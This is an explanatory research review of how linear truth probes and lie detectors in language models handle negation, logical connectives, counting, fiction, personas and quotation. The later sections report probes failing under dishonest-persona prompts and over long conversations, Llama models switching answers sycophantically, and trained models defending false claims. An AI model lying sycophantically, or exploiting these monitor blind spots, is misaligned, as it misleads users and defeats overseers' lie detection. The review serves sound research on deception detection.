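A sentiment probe can correctly score "not sad" near zero, but a truth probe that scored "Paris is not in Italy" near zero would have failed to separate true from false. Researchers also can't label negated sentiment by rule, as they can with the truth of negated statements, because a rule that labelled every negated positive word as negative would mislabel "never better".

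Negation may also make a text seem negative regardless of what it negates. Truong, Otmakhova and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting subword tokenization*, asked three models for the sentiment of words with a negating prefix or suffix, such as "uninteresting". The models were almost always right about negative words, but LLaMA-2 and Flan-T5 often called neutral words negative too. These results come from the models' answers, not probe scores, but if "not" lowers a probe's score in the same way, AUROC among negated sentences won't reveal it. Comparing scores within neutral pairs such as "The film was long" and "The film was not long" would.

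A single direction may also miss much of how a model represents sentiment. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (Du, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes 221 events in positive and negative versions, varying the tone and intended audience. In Llama, Mistral and Gemma, one shared sentiment direction accounted for only 17% to 30% of the squared difference between the two versions of a typical pair. A probe along that direction would not detect any changes negation could make to the rest of the difference.

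High accuracy on ordinary text doesn't rule out these problems. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (Khan, Ather and colleagues, 2026), a probe that used only eight emotion scores from Qwen2.5-3B correctly classified 90.7% of tweets as positive or negative, but that figure combines negated and affirmative tweets. Kiritchenko and Mohammad's data allow a more specific test because they include human ratings for 336 pairs of a word and its negated form. Researchers could check whether negation changes a probe's score about as much as it changes the human rating.

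## Do truth probes follow "and", "or" and counting?

"And" and "or" join two statements, so the truth of the sentence depends on both. Before a probe can read that truth, the model has to complete three steps described by Bao and colleagues: judge each statement, recognise the logical operation that the connective stands for, and apply it to the two results. For "Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Spain", the model has to judge the first statement true and the second false, then conclude that the whole sentence is false.

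A probe can classify many such sentences correctly even if the model never performs the last step, so success is harder to interpret here than for negation.

### What a probe can do with two separate truth values

If the activation at the full stop held only two numbers, one for each part, with 1 for true and 0 for false, a linear probe could add them.

| First part | Second part | Sum | "And" | "Or" | "Exactly one" |
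|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 2 | True | True | False |
| True | False | 1 | False | True | True |
| False | True | 1 | False | True | True |
| False | False | 0 | False | False | False |

A cut-off of 1.5 works for "and", and 0.5 works for "or". No cut-off works for "exactly one", because the true sentences score higher than some false ones and lower than others. This is the exclusive-or pattern again, so weighting the parts differently doesn't help.

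One probe could even handle both "and" and "or". If the word "or" adds a fixed vector that raises the score by 1, a cut-off of 1.5 works for both. Success on both therefore doesn't show that the model has combined the parts, unlike success on both affirmative and negated statements.

### Why averaging the parts scores so well

Marks and Tegmark built 1,500 conjunctions and 1,500 disjunctions from their city sentences, using the templates "It is the case both that … and that …" and "It is the case either that … or that …". They chose the parts independently. Each part of a conjunction had a probability of 1/√2 (about 0.71) of being true, and each part of a disjunction had a probability of about 0.29. These values make half of the sentences in each dataset true. They also determine how many true parts the sentences have:

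| True parts | Share of conjunctions | Share of disjunctions |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 50% (true) | 9% (true) |
| One | 41% (false) | 41% (true) |
| None | 9% (false) | 50% (false) |

A probe that averaged the truth of the parts would give these three groups scores of 1, 0.5 and 0. In both datasets, every true sentence would score higher than every false one, so the AUROC would be 1. Subtracting each dataset's average activation first, as Marks and Tegmark do, would also make accuracy perfect, because it would put the cut-off between the true and false scores for each connective. Real scores are noisier, but a high AUROC can't rule out averaging.

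Even a probe that read only one part, such as the last, would have an AUROC of 0.79 on either dataset.

Sentences with one true part are the ones that expose averaging. "Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Spain" should score as low as a conjunction of two false statements. With "or" in place of "and", it should score as high as a disjunction of two true ones. An averaging probe would put both versions halfway. To test for this, researchers could take the average score s for each row of the truth table and calculate

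s(true, true) − s(true, false) − s(false, true) + s(false, false)

One test of whether a probe follows "and" and "or" is to add its scores for the cases where both parts are true and where both are false, then subtract its scores for the two mixed cases. If the probe scores true sentences 1 and false ones 0, the result is 1 for "and" and −1 for "or". If it only computes a weighted sum of the parts' truth values, the result is 0, even if the word "or" adds a fixed vector, because that vector cancels out. The main studies of probes on joined sentences report results by dataset or topic rather than by truth-table row, so they don't show which of these the probes do.

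Another test uses probabilities. *JevBench* (2026), which tests whether models' probabilities are consistent with one another, includes these limits:

- The probability of "A and B" can't exceed the smaller of the two separate probabilities, or be less than their sum minus 1.
- The probability of "A or B" can't be less than the larger of the two, or exceed their sum.

If a probe gives two statements probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, it should give their conjunction at most 0.1 and their disjunction at least 0.9. A probe that gives both compounds the average, 0.5, breaks both limits. This check needs no labels, so it would also work for statements whose truth nobody knows.

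### Probes trained on single statements

Bao and colleagues trained four kinds of probe on affirmative and negated single statements about six topics, then tested them on conjunctions and disjunctions in Llama-3.1-8B. Every probe scored an AUROC above 0.5 on every topic for both connectives. The scores were notably higher for "and" than for "or" on three topics: animals, chemical symbols and Spanish words. Bao and colleagues suggest that disjunctions may be harder for the model to interpret.

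They again counted any AUROC above 0.5 as successful transfer. A probe can reach about 0.79 on conjunctions built this way by reading only one part, so passing that test is little evidence that the model has combined the parts.

The "or" sentences, which come from Bürger and colleagues, also differ from those of Marks and Tegmark. For five of the six topics, they offer two alternatives for one subject, such as Azerbaijan or Russia as the location of the city of Korla, so at most one part can be true. In English, "or" sometimes means "one or the other but not both", which would make a sentence with two true parts false. That ambiguity can't explain the weaker results on the three topics, because their "or" sentences never have two true parts.

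It could matter in *ccs on compound sentences*, a forum post that tested CCS, the method that trains probes without labels, on Llama 3 70B. The sentences joined answers to questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, and two answers to the same question can both be right. CCS probes trained on single answers were 76% accurate on single answers, 75% on "and" and 61% on "or", where random probes averaged 55%. Logistic regression trained with labels on each type of sentence reached about 97% on all three, so the activations contained the information needed to classify "or" sentences. But by the truth-table argument, that information could have been just whether each part was true.

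The post suggests adding the rules of probability to the CCS loss, for example by penalising a probe when its probability for "A and B" differs from the product of its probabilities for A and for B. That rule holds only if A and B are independent. The matching rule for "or" would give "Korla is in Azerbaijan or Russia" a probability of 0.75 if each country had a probability of 0.5, although the right answer would be 1, because Korla can't be in both. The limits in *JevBench* avoid this problem.

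### Models' own answers to "or" sentences

Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, asked seven models to label the same kinds of sentence "True" or "False". With a neutral instruction, their accuracy was:

| Model | "And" | "Or" |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93% | 53% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 95% | 90% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 78% | 63% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94% | 81% |
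| Mistral-7B | 89% | 82% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 90% | 55% |

Every model did worse on "or", and size alone doesn't explain the gaps, since Mistral-7B did far better than the larger Qwen2.5-14B.

One possible explanation is that some models answer "False" whenever they find a false part in a sentence. In five of the six topics, every true "or" sentence contains a false part, so a model doing this would be right about every conjunction but only about 51% of the disjunctions, which is close to the results for Llama-3.1-8B and the two Qwen models. However, answering "False" to nearly every "or" sentence would produce similar figures, and Long and colleagues don't report how often the models gave each answer.

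Answers near chance also don't prove that a model has failed to work out the truth of the sentence. Laubrock found base models that answered poorly about negated statements even though probes could read their truth almost perfectly. Long and colleagues' results suggest the same may be true for "or". They trained probes on affirmative and negated statements and tested them on six sets of conjunctions, six sets of disjunctions and two sets of more varied claims. In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe along the general truth direction t_G reached 86% accuracy at layer 16, compared with 75% for logistic regression. If all 14 sets counted equally, a probe that guessed on the six "or" sets could have averaged at most 79%. The t_G probe therefore probably did better than chance on "or", and may have beaten the model's own answers, but it could have done so just by averaging the parts.

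### Counting cities

"Exactly two of these five cities are in Germany" is a better test, because it is false when either too few or too many of the cities are in Germany. Adding up the true parts therefore can't separate true sentences from false ones, just as it can't for "exactly one".

Poulis and colleagues tested sentences like this alongside simpler ones about the same kind of fact. The table also shows, for each task, how much of the activation variance lies along the truth direction at layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

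| Task | Example | Variance along the truth direction |
|---|---|---|
| One fact | "The city of Paris is in France." | 17.0% |
| Conjunction | A sentence stating both that Paris is in France and that Dortmund is in Germany | 29.3% |
| Counting, two cities | "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille." | 3.3% |
| Counting, five cities | "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." | 1.1% |
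| Two counts, six cities | The same, but with one count for Germany and another for Greece | 1.1% |

Probes trained on single facts transferred well to conjunctions at layer 25 but poorly to the longer counting tasks. Training on the harder task of two-city counting didn't solve the problem. That probe had an AUROC of 0.57 on five-city counting, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on five-city counting.

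Poulis and colleagues varied the length of the list to find where the difficulty begins, training a new probe for each length. The AUROC was close to 1 for two cities, dropped at three, and changed little at four and five. They point out that a model can check "exactly 2" of two cities without counting, by checking whether both are in the country. The sentence is then equivalent to an "and" statement, so counting only becomes necessary with a third city.

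This also suggests why the two-city probe failed. It may have learned that more matching cities make a sentence more likely to be true. That rule would work on two-city lists but be close to chance on five-city lists, where a higher count can make the sentence false. The score of 0.57 is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it, because the probe could have learned something else that applies only to short lists.

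The AUROC of 0.82 also suggests that the model had at least partly compared the two numbers, unless the probe relied on some other pattern in the data. If the activation held only the actual count and the stated number, each as a position along its own direction, a linear probe could detect which was larger but not whether they were equal. Poulis and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may pick up features that merely correlate with truth, and they note that sentences get longer as the tasks get harder.

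Poulis and colleagues argue that the model's inability to do the task can't explain the failed transfer, because truth is linearly readable in five-city sentences. Their argument is only partly convincing, since the AUROC of 0.82 is far below the near-perfect scores on the simpler tasks, and they didn't check how well the models themselves answered. The model may count badly, or it may store the result at another token or in a non-linear form. The pattern held in all four models they tested, but these had only 2 to 9 billion parameters and were not reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

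The results were similar for arithmetic. Probes trained on equations with one operation, such as "37 + 15 = 52", did much worse on equations with two operations and worse still on those with three. Probes trained on two-operation equations had an AUROC below 0.65 on three-operation equations.

### Asking the model to judge correctness

A model that reads a bare statement has no particular reason to work out whether it is true. As mentioned earlier, the truth direction changed substantially when Poulis and colleagues placed statements between "Is the following correct?" and "Answer:". They then varied the prompt to see which part of it was responsible:

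| Before the statement | After the statement | Truth direction compared with the bare statement |
|---|---|---|
| "Is the following correct?" | Nothing | Very similar |
| "Is the following correct?" | "Answer:" or "Answer." | Very different |
| "Read the following sentence." | "Answer:" | Different, but less so |
| "Green table running bright." | "Answer:" | Different, but less so |

The question alone had little effect, and changing the colon to a full stop made almost no difference. The shift therefore depends largely on having "Answer" after the statement, and adding the question makes it larger. A likely reason is that the model computes its true-or-false answer at that point, whereas at the end of a bare statement it only has to predict the next text. Differently worded questions gave closely aligned directions, which fits this explanation.

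Asking for a judgment also improved some kinds of transfer. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, adding a question raised the average AUROC of probes trained on one-operation equations from 0.96 to 1.0 on single facts, negations and conjunctions. Probes trained on two-operation equations transferred weakly without a question but reached 0.96 with one. In the Gemma models, adding a question mainly improved transfer from counting to simpler facts.

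None of the prompts fixed the poor transfer from simple facts to counting. For equations with three operations, a probe trained and tested with "Is the following correct?" had an AUROC of only 0.59. Asking the question may make the form of the model's verdict more consistent, but it doesn't make up for a calculation the model hasn't done.

### "Not both", double negation and "if … then"

None of these studies tested nested operators or conditionals, and there appears to be no published test of truth probes on them. The closest work is *France or Spain or Germany or France* (2026), which examined "or" sentences that mention the same item twice. It swapped activations between sentences and found that models represent each mention differently according to its context. That is useful for interpreting a complicated sentence, but the paper didn't test whether a probe could detect the sentence's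 truth.

"Not both" sentences would be a good test because an averaging probe would get an AUROC of 0 on them. "It is not the case that both Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany" is false because both parts are true, but an averaging probe would score it above every true sentence of this form.

Double negation is a weaker test by itself, because a probe that ignored both negations would still correctly label "It is not the case that Paris is not in France" as true. Researchers would need to mix such sentences with single negations, which the same probe would get wrong.

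Statements of the form "if … then" are hard to label. In elementary logic, a conditional is false only if its first part is true and its second part is false, so "If Paris is in Italy, then Dortmund is in Spain" counts as true, though few people would call it true. The "if" clause also acts as a premise, and Poulis and colleagues note that earlier work found a premise can shift a probe's assessment of the statement after it. General claims would be easier to label. For example, "If a city is in France, it is in Europe" is true and "If a city is in Europe, it is in France" is false. The parts of these claims also have no truth values of their own that a probe could average.

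## What does a truth probe report when a sentence is supposed, fictional or spoken in a role?

In the text "Suppose Paris is in Italy. Then the Eiffel Tower is in Italy", the second sentence is false in the real world but follows from the supposition. (A probe's score on "Then Paris is in Europe" would reveal little, because that sentence is true either way.) Novels and role-play raise the same problem because they also have a frame, meaning a supposition, story or character that changes which statements count as true.

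A truth probe could track what is true in the real world, what is true within the supposition, story or role, or what the prompt leads the model to say. The last two usually agree, but they differ when the model has to play a liar.

| Statement | True in the real world? | True within the frame? | What the prompt calls for? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The Eiffel Tower is in Italy", after supposing that Paris is | No | Yes | Yes |
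| "Peter Pan can fly", in a summary of the story | No | Yes | Yes |
| "The Earth is flat", from a model playing a flat-earther | No | Yes, for the character | Yes |
| "Paris is in Italy", from a model posing as a dishonest person | No | No | Yes |
| "Paris is in France", from the same model | Yes | Yes | No |

A probe should track either real-world truth or truth within the supposition, story or role, depending on its use. Someone checking a chatbot's medical claims wants real-world truth, even if the chatbot is playing a medieval physician, while someone studying whether a model reasons correctly from a hypothesis wants to know what is true under that hypothesis.

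### How a premise changes the score of a conclusion

No published study appears to have tested truth probes on sentences with "suppose". The closest work uses premises that the text presents as correct or incorrect. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, tested probes in Llama-2 and OLMo models of 7 or 13 billion parameters on premises paired with conclusions. The pairs came from EntailmentBank, which covers school science, and SNLI, which describes pictures that the model is not given. In an SNLI example, the text may present the premise "Four children are playing in some water" as correct, followed by the conclusion "The children are wet", also presented as correct.

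The table shows the average probability of the conclusion according to a logistic regression probe in Llama-2-7B. The probe's training texts contained no premises.

| Premise | EntailmentBank | SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Supports the conclusion, called correct | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| Supports the conclusion, called incorrect | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Contradicts the conclusion, called incorrect | 0.41 | 0.28 |
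| Contradicts the conclusion, called correct | 0.24 | 0.31 |

The probe was trained without premises, yet adding them shifted its scores substantially in the right direction. Schouten and colleagues found no layer where a probe was accurate but ignored the premise, so choosing another layer would not have made an accurate probe's scores independent of context.

Irrelevant text also shifted this probe's scores. Replacing the premise with random characters shifted them about as much as the real premise did (1.04 times as much on EntailmentBank and 0.99 times on SNLI), and an unrelated premise shifted them 0.90 and 1.11 times as much. These ratios ignore the direction of the shift, so the errors could partly cancel out in an average, but the score of any single sentence is unreliable. Training on texts with premises reduced the ratios to between 0.52 and 0.72.

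If the model accepts the label "incorrect", a supporting premise with that label should no longer raise the conclusion's score. The label should make no difference if the model uses its own estimate of whether the premise is true. Both patterns would be reasonable, and the EntailmentBank scores fall between them. On SNLI, the label made almost no difference. This is more likely because the score reflects the premise's embedded content and is barely affected by the word "incorrect", much as some early truth probes failed to account for "not", than because the model uses its own estimate. It has little basis for one, since it can't see the picture.

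In the later layers of OLMo-7B, instruction tuning made the probe scores depend more on whether the text called the premise correct.

Schouten and colleagues also tested whether the model uses the truth direction to draw the conclusion. In layers 8 to 14 of Llama-2-13B, they moved the activations of premises described as correct in the text towards "false", then scored the conclusion along the same direction. The probability of supported conclusions fell by at most about ten percentage points, and the probability of contradicted conclusions rose. A premise's position along the direction therefore affects the conclusion's position, but the effect is modest, which suggests that the model also passes information from premise to conclusion in other ways.

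Context can also change the truth direction. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma compared the vectors that encode a statement's truth with and without context in four models. The two vectors were roughly perpendicular in early layers and converged in the middle layers. A probe trained on statements without context should therefore be more likely to work on statements in context if it reads a middle layer.

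### Truth within a story

Most readers take "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" to be true of *The Lord of the Rings*, even without the words "in the novel". *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* tested whether truth probes also classify fictional statements by what is true in the story, without such a cue. It used definitional ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical, logical, fictional and ethical statements. The false fictional statements included "Captain America's real name is Tony Stark".

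In Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on any one kind of sentence transferred well to the others. A probe trained on real-world facts therefore tends to score "Peter Pan can fly" higher than "Peter Pan cannot fly", as a probe that tracked truth within the story would.

This AUROC compares true fictional statements only with false fictional ones, so it doesn't show whether "Peter Pan can fly" scores as high as "Paris is in France", or even above the probe's cut-off. The probe could also be succeeding partly through word association, since "Captain America" and "Steve Rogers" often occur together, just as "Paris" and "France" do.

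In an earlier experiment, described in a forum post, a lie detector was trained on Mistral-7B's activations while the model produced facts and lies. The detector recognised lies on new topics, but it also flagged fiction the model wrote. This shows why the level of the scores matters as well as their order. A story can contain statements that are true within it and still score low overall, which would cause a false alarm in a detector with a fixed cut-off.

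The detector also fired when the model wrote correct code, solved simple reasoning problems or answered "No" to a harmless question. According to the post, it may have been detecting anything other than recalling facts. Adding stories to the training data as examples of honest text largely stopped the false alarms on fiction, but not those on reasoning.

*Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) studies statements that are neither true nor false of the real world. Some come from well-known fiction, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean". Others use invented names, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates". The study covers 21 models and statements about city locations, medical treatments and word definitions.

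The researchers first trained a probe to separate true statements from everything else. They then moved one group of "neither" statements into the "true" class and retrained the probe. The retrained probe rejected less than 2% of the actually true statements about cities that it had accepted before, less than 4% of those about medicine and less than 8% of those about word definitions.

In a second experiment, they put 100 of the "neither" statements in the prompt and asked the model to label a factually true statement as true, false or neither. The table shows the median share of previously accepted truths that the models now rejected. Each range covers two versions of the statements.

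| Statements in the prompt | Cities | Word definitions |
|---|---|---|
| From fiction | 17–27% | 29–34% |
| With invented names | 51–53% | 49–67% |

In the probe experiment, only the probe's training labels changed. The model never saw the extra statements as context, so its activations for the real truths were the same before and after. The experiment therefore can't show that the models' internal representations stayed stable while their answers changed. The low rates show that labelling fiction "true" hardly affects how a probe classifies real truths. How a probe trained only on real truths and falsehoods would classify fiction remains untested, because the original training data also included fictional statements, labelled "not true".

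The prompting results suggest that familiar fiction affects a model's answers less than unfamiliar names do. But a model that has just read 100 statements about places that don't exist may answer "neither" because it treats the next statement as part of the same invented world.

### When the expected answer is false

In two further datasets from *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, factual truth conflicts with what the user expects. In one, the user tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, and a true or false statement follows. A false statement is labelled honest because it does what the user asked, and a true one is labelled a lie. A probe that tracked factual truth would have an AUROC near 0, and one that tracked the expected behaviour would score near 1. Probes trained on the five ordinary kinds of truth scored about 0.55, so they tracked neither reliably.

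A probe trained on the dishonest-person data had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary statements. Flipping its sign would give about 0.72, so the probe had partly learned real-world truth with the labels reversed.

The other dataset contains sycophantic lies, in which a model changes its answer to agree with the user. The model first answered multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics, then received each question again with an answer from a user who claimed impressive qualifications. Llama-3.3-70B switched to the user's answer 8.5% of the time. The dataset pairs these cases with ones in which the user had suggested the model's original answer, so the model agrees with the user in both. Probes trained on ordinary truths again scored about 0.55.

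Post-training seems to contribute to this failure. Probes trained on other kinds of truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base versions of Llama 70B and 8B, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions.

A probe trained on all the datasets together did about as well on each as the best specialised probe. The paper concludes that the models do have general truth directions, which probes trained on a narrow range of data fail to find.

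But that probe has to rank true statements above false ones after an ordinary prompt and below them after the instruction to be dishonest, so it can't be detecting real-world truth alone. By the exclusive-or argument, a linear probe can do this only if the activations combine the statement's truth with the instruction, for example by representing whether the statement is what the prompt calls for. The joint probe may therefore mix several features that each work on some of the datasets.

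The steering results fit this interpretation. The paper steered Llama-3.1-8B on factual questions using one general direction and 14 specific ones extracted from the model. The specific directions raised the log-probability of the right answer relative to a wrong one by 0.05 on average, while the general direction lowered it by 0.07. Both effects are small. The paper suggests that the general direction may be a combination of specific ones, and that only the specific ones affect the output.

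### Predicting which probes will transfer

Ordinary cosine similarity between two probes' directions was a poor guide to whether they transferred. Across pairs of datasets, it accounted for 56% of the variation in AUROC (R² = 0.56). A version weighted by the covariance of the activations accounted for 98%. For probe directions a and b, this version is

similarity = aᵀΣb / (√(aᵀΣa) · √(bᵀΣb))

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, which records how much they vary along each dimension and how the dimensions vary together. Without Σ, the formula is the ordinary cosine.

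The weighting matters because Llama-3.3-70B's activations have 8,192 dimensions, but most of their variation lies along fewer than 100 directions. Two probes' weights can differ greatly along the remaining directions without affecting their scores.

Suppose the activations have two independent dimensions, with variances of 1 and 0.01. The probes a = (1, 3) and b = (1, −3) have an ordinary cosine of (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, which suggests that they are nearly opposite. Their weighted similarity is (1 − 0.09)/(1 + 0.09), or about 0.83, because the dimension in which they disagree hardly varies.

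The quantity aᵀΣb is the covariance of the two probes' scores on the test data, so the formula is the correlation between those scores. This makes the R² of 0.98 less surprising, because if a probe trained on the test domain separates true from false almost perfectly, another probe whose scores closely follow it will too. The measure also requires a probe trained on the test domain, so it can explain why transfer failed but can't predict how a probe will do on a kind of lie without labelled examples.

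### Personas with false beliefs

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* examines models playing characters who reject basic facts. Its 15 personas include a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from Orwell's *1984*. Three models each answered 1,486 questions twice, once as a helpful assistant and once as a persona, which gave 8,916 responses. The dataset includes only questions that all three models answered correctly as the assistant and incorrectly as the persona.

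In the original responses, every false answer follows a persona's prompt, so a probe could succeed just by detecting that prompt. The paper therefore also placed both the true and the false answer after the persona's prompt. For example, the flat-earther prompt precedes both "the Earth is round" and "the Earth is flat".

The table shows AUROCs for eight earlier probes, one of them in two versions, and for a new probe. An AUROC near 1 means the probe follows the facts, and one near 0 means it follows the persona.

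| What the probe was trained on | Llama 3.3 70B, original prompts | Llama 3.3 70B, persona prompt | Gemma 3 27B, persona prompt | Gemma 4 31B, persona prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual statements, affirmative and negated | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| The same statements in a chat | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.22 |
| Facts after an instruction to be honest or untruthful | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
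| Facts after an instruction to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Role-play with a reason to lie or tell the truth | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| Truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| "Yes" and "No" to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.92 |
| "Yes" and "No" to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
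| New probe | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.99 |

With the original prompts, most of the probes look reliable on Llama. When the persona's prompt comes before both answers, only the new probe and the one trained on pairs of replies to the same prompt track the facts closely in all three models. Several others track the facts in one model and the persona in another, so a probe's training data alone doesn't determine which it will track.

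When the paper placed both answers after the assistant's prompt instead, the "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.99 on Llama, so inserting answers that the model would not have given doesn't explain the drop.

To find out what the probes were tracking, the paper built three tests that each set the truth against another feature:

- **Likelihood:** A game awards points for false answers, and the examples in the prompt make a false answer much more likely.
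- **Persona belief:** The model plays Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13. The prompt says that the reply may agree or disagree with her.
- **Compliance:** The prompt demands an answer in square brackets. The right answer to 7 + 6 appears as "(13)" and a wrong one as "[11]".

Compliance was the biggest problem on Llama. All but one of the earlier versions had an AUROC below 0.4, so they tended to rank incorrect answers in the required brackets above correct answers in the wrong brackets. The "Are you being deceptive?" probe was the exception, with an AUROC of 0.96, but it was inverted on the original persona data and completely inverted on the Nora test.

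The new probe is also trained on examples in which obeying the prompt means giving a false answer. The instruction "always answer with No" might precede a question about whether oxygen has the symbol O, for instance. Both "Yes" and "No" appear as answers, each labelled true or false according to the facts. The new probe reads the token that ends the model's turn. Moving the factual-statement probe from the last token of the statement to this end-of-turn token raised its AUROC under Llama's persona prompts from 0.61 to 0.90. Adding the examples with forced false answers raised it to 0.98.

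The new probe did worst on fictional personas. On Gemma 3, its AUROC for a wizard from the *Harry Potter* books was only 0.69. The paper suggests that models learn so much about fictional worlds that they don't cleanly separate facts about them from facts about the real world.

### Roles that develop during a conversation

A model can also take on a role without a prompt that assigns it. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Gemma 3 27B as it processed "Yes" or "No" after a factual question. When the user announced "opposite day" and a few reversed answers followed, the probe's ranking inverted. They suspected that the probe had learned which answer the model should give, which is normally the true one.

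They therefore added opposite-day examples to the training data, labelled by what is actually true. They then tested the new probe on longer conversations. In one, an AI system starts talking about the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. The probe still ranked answers to general science questions correctly, but it reversed the ranking on questions about the conversation's topic. The model's own accuracy on questions about chakras fell from 78% to 0%.

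Replaying a script that the model had not written also produced the inversion. In a script where two AI systems argue about whether they are conscious, the probe's ranking switched back and forth depending on whose turn it was. Science-fiction stories had much less effect, even one about a conscious AI with the model's own name. Casting the model as a speaker apparently affects the ranking more than presenting the same ideas in an explicit story.

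Training on forced false answers protected the new probe in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* against personas assigned in a single prompt. The probe may still fail in longer conversations, which the paper did not test. In Lampinen and colleagues' experiments, a similar remedy that used examples of reversed answers did not prevent inversion on the topic under discussion.

### A flaw in the probe, or the persona's beliefs?

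A probe that scores a flat-earther's claim as true may have learned the wrong feature, such as compliance, or it may be correctly detecting what the model represents as true for the character it is playing. The switching between two speakers fits the second explanation, and Lampinen and colleagues think the switches reflect the role a model is playing at the time rather than a lasting change in its knowledge. But the role also determines which answer comes next, so a probe that tracked the expected answer would switch in the same way.

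The Nora test separates belief from expected behaviour, because the prompt doesn't require the reply to match her belief. On Llama, most of the earlier probes ranked the true answer above the one Nora believes. The "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.99 on this test but only 0.14 on compliance, which suggests that it inverts under persona prompts because it follows what the model is supposed to say. But on Gemma 4, the probe scored at least 0.99 on all three tests and still only 0.17 under persona prompts, so some other feature must be involved.

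Another approach is to score claims that a persona would accept but that the model has not made. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) does this mainly with historical personas in Llama 3.3 70B. Each persona had one set of false statements that people of the time believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" for Darwin, and another set that they would have rejected. The statements appeared in the user's message.

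Prompting the model to play a persona lowered the scores of the believed falsehoods less than those of the rejected ones, but the two sets still scored about the same. Fine-tuning on 300 in-character answers also had little effect. On a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1, it raised the believed falsehoods by only 0.05, to 0.43. They must have scored about 0.38 before fine-tuning, so the probe placed these outdated theories well above ordinary falsehoods even without a persona.

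More intensive training had larger effects. The table compares the rise in probe scores with how often the model stood by a false claim when challenged.

| Training | Rise in score | Claims defended |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in character | 0.05 | 14% |
| Open Character Training, which trains a model on a written description of a character's worldview | 0.12 | 62% |
| Emergent misalignment, in which training on bad medical advice makes a model misbehave more broadly | 0.28 | 56% |

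The emergent misalignment figures are not directly comparable with the others because they cover different falsehoods. The 0.28 is for claims such as denials of historical atrocities.

When a prompt creates the persona, the evidence mostly points to a flaw in the probe. The model produces the character's claims, but its activations barely move towards "true" when the same claims appear in a user's message. After deeper training, a probe is more plausibly detecting a real change in what the model represents as true.

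A further experiment could separate the explanations more directly by having a model play a flat-earther in two situations, once speaking freely and once working undercover as an astronomer. A probe that follows the facts should rank "The Earth is round" above "The Earth is flat" both times, and one that follows the character's beliefs should do the reverse both times. A probe that follows expected behaviour should change its ranking when the character goes undercover.

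## Can probes tell a claim or request that is made from one that is only quoted?

"Tom says the Earth is flat" is true if Tom says so, even though "The Earth is flat" is false. Philosophers of language distinguish between using words and mentioning them, and someone who only mentions a claim is not making it. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) gives the examples "Bananas have a peel", which uses the word "bananas", and "Dan said 'Bananas'", which mentions it.

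The same is true of requests. Suppose a user pastes in a news story that quotes a man asking a chatbot how to build a bomb, then asks for a summary. The message contains a harmful request, but the user hasn't made it. Intent here means the purpose of a user's request, which in this case is to get a summary. (Whether a model itself intends to deceive is a separate question.)

### What a correct probe should do, and at which token

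In "Tom says the Earth is flat", a fact-checking probe should give the claim "the Earth is flat" a low score whoever says it, while a probe for the truth of the whole sentence should give a high score if Tom did say it. The claim and the sentence end at the same word, so the choice of token can't separate them, and the two probes need different directions. In "'The Earth is flat' is what Tom says", the fact-checking probe can read the end of the quotation, and the whole-sentence probe should read the end of the sentence.

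An intent probe should normally read the end of the user's message, because the model has not processed everything the user asks for until then. A high score at the end of the quoted bomb request may correctly describe the quotation, but it shouldn't set off an alarm by itself. The score should be low by the end of the message.

### Separating another person's belief from the facts

To evaluate a report about Tom, a model has to represent his view of the world separately from its own. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) tested whether linear probes could detect both views. In one story, Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version and misses it in the other. The researchers added a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk" and recorded the output of each attention head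 in Mistral-7B-Instruct at the last token. They trained one set of probes to detect whether the statement was true and another to detect whether Noor believed it.

Many heads gave accurate readings of the facts. Most did no better than chance on the character's belief, but a group in the middle layers exceeded 80% accuracy.

That group is good evidence that the model had combined the relevant information. Noor's belief matches the facts when she sees the swap and contradicts them when she doesn't. Whether she believes a statement therefore depends on an exclusive-or of whether it is true and whether she saw the swap, which a linear probe can't compute by itself.

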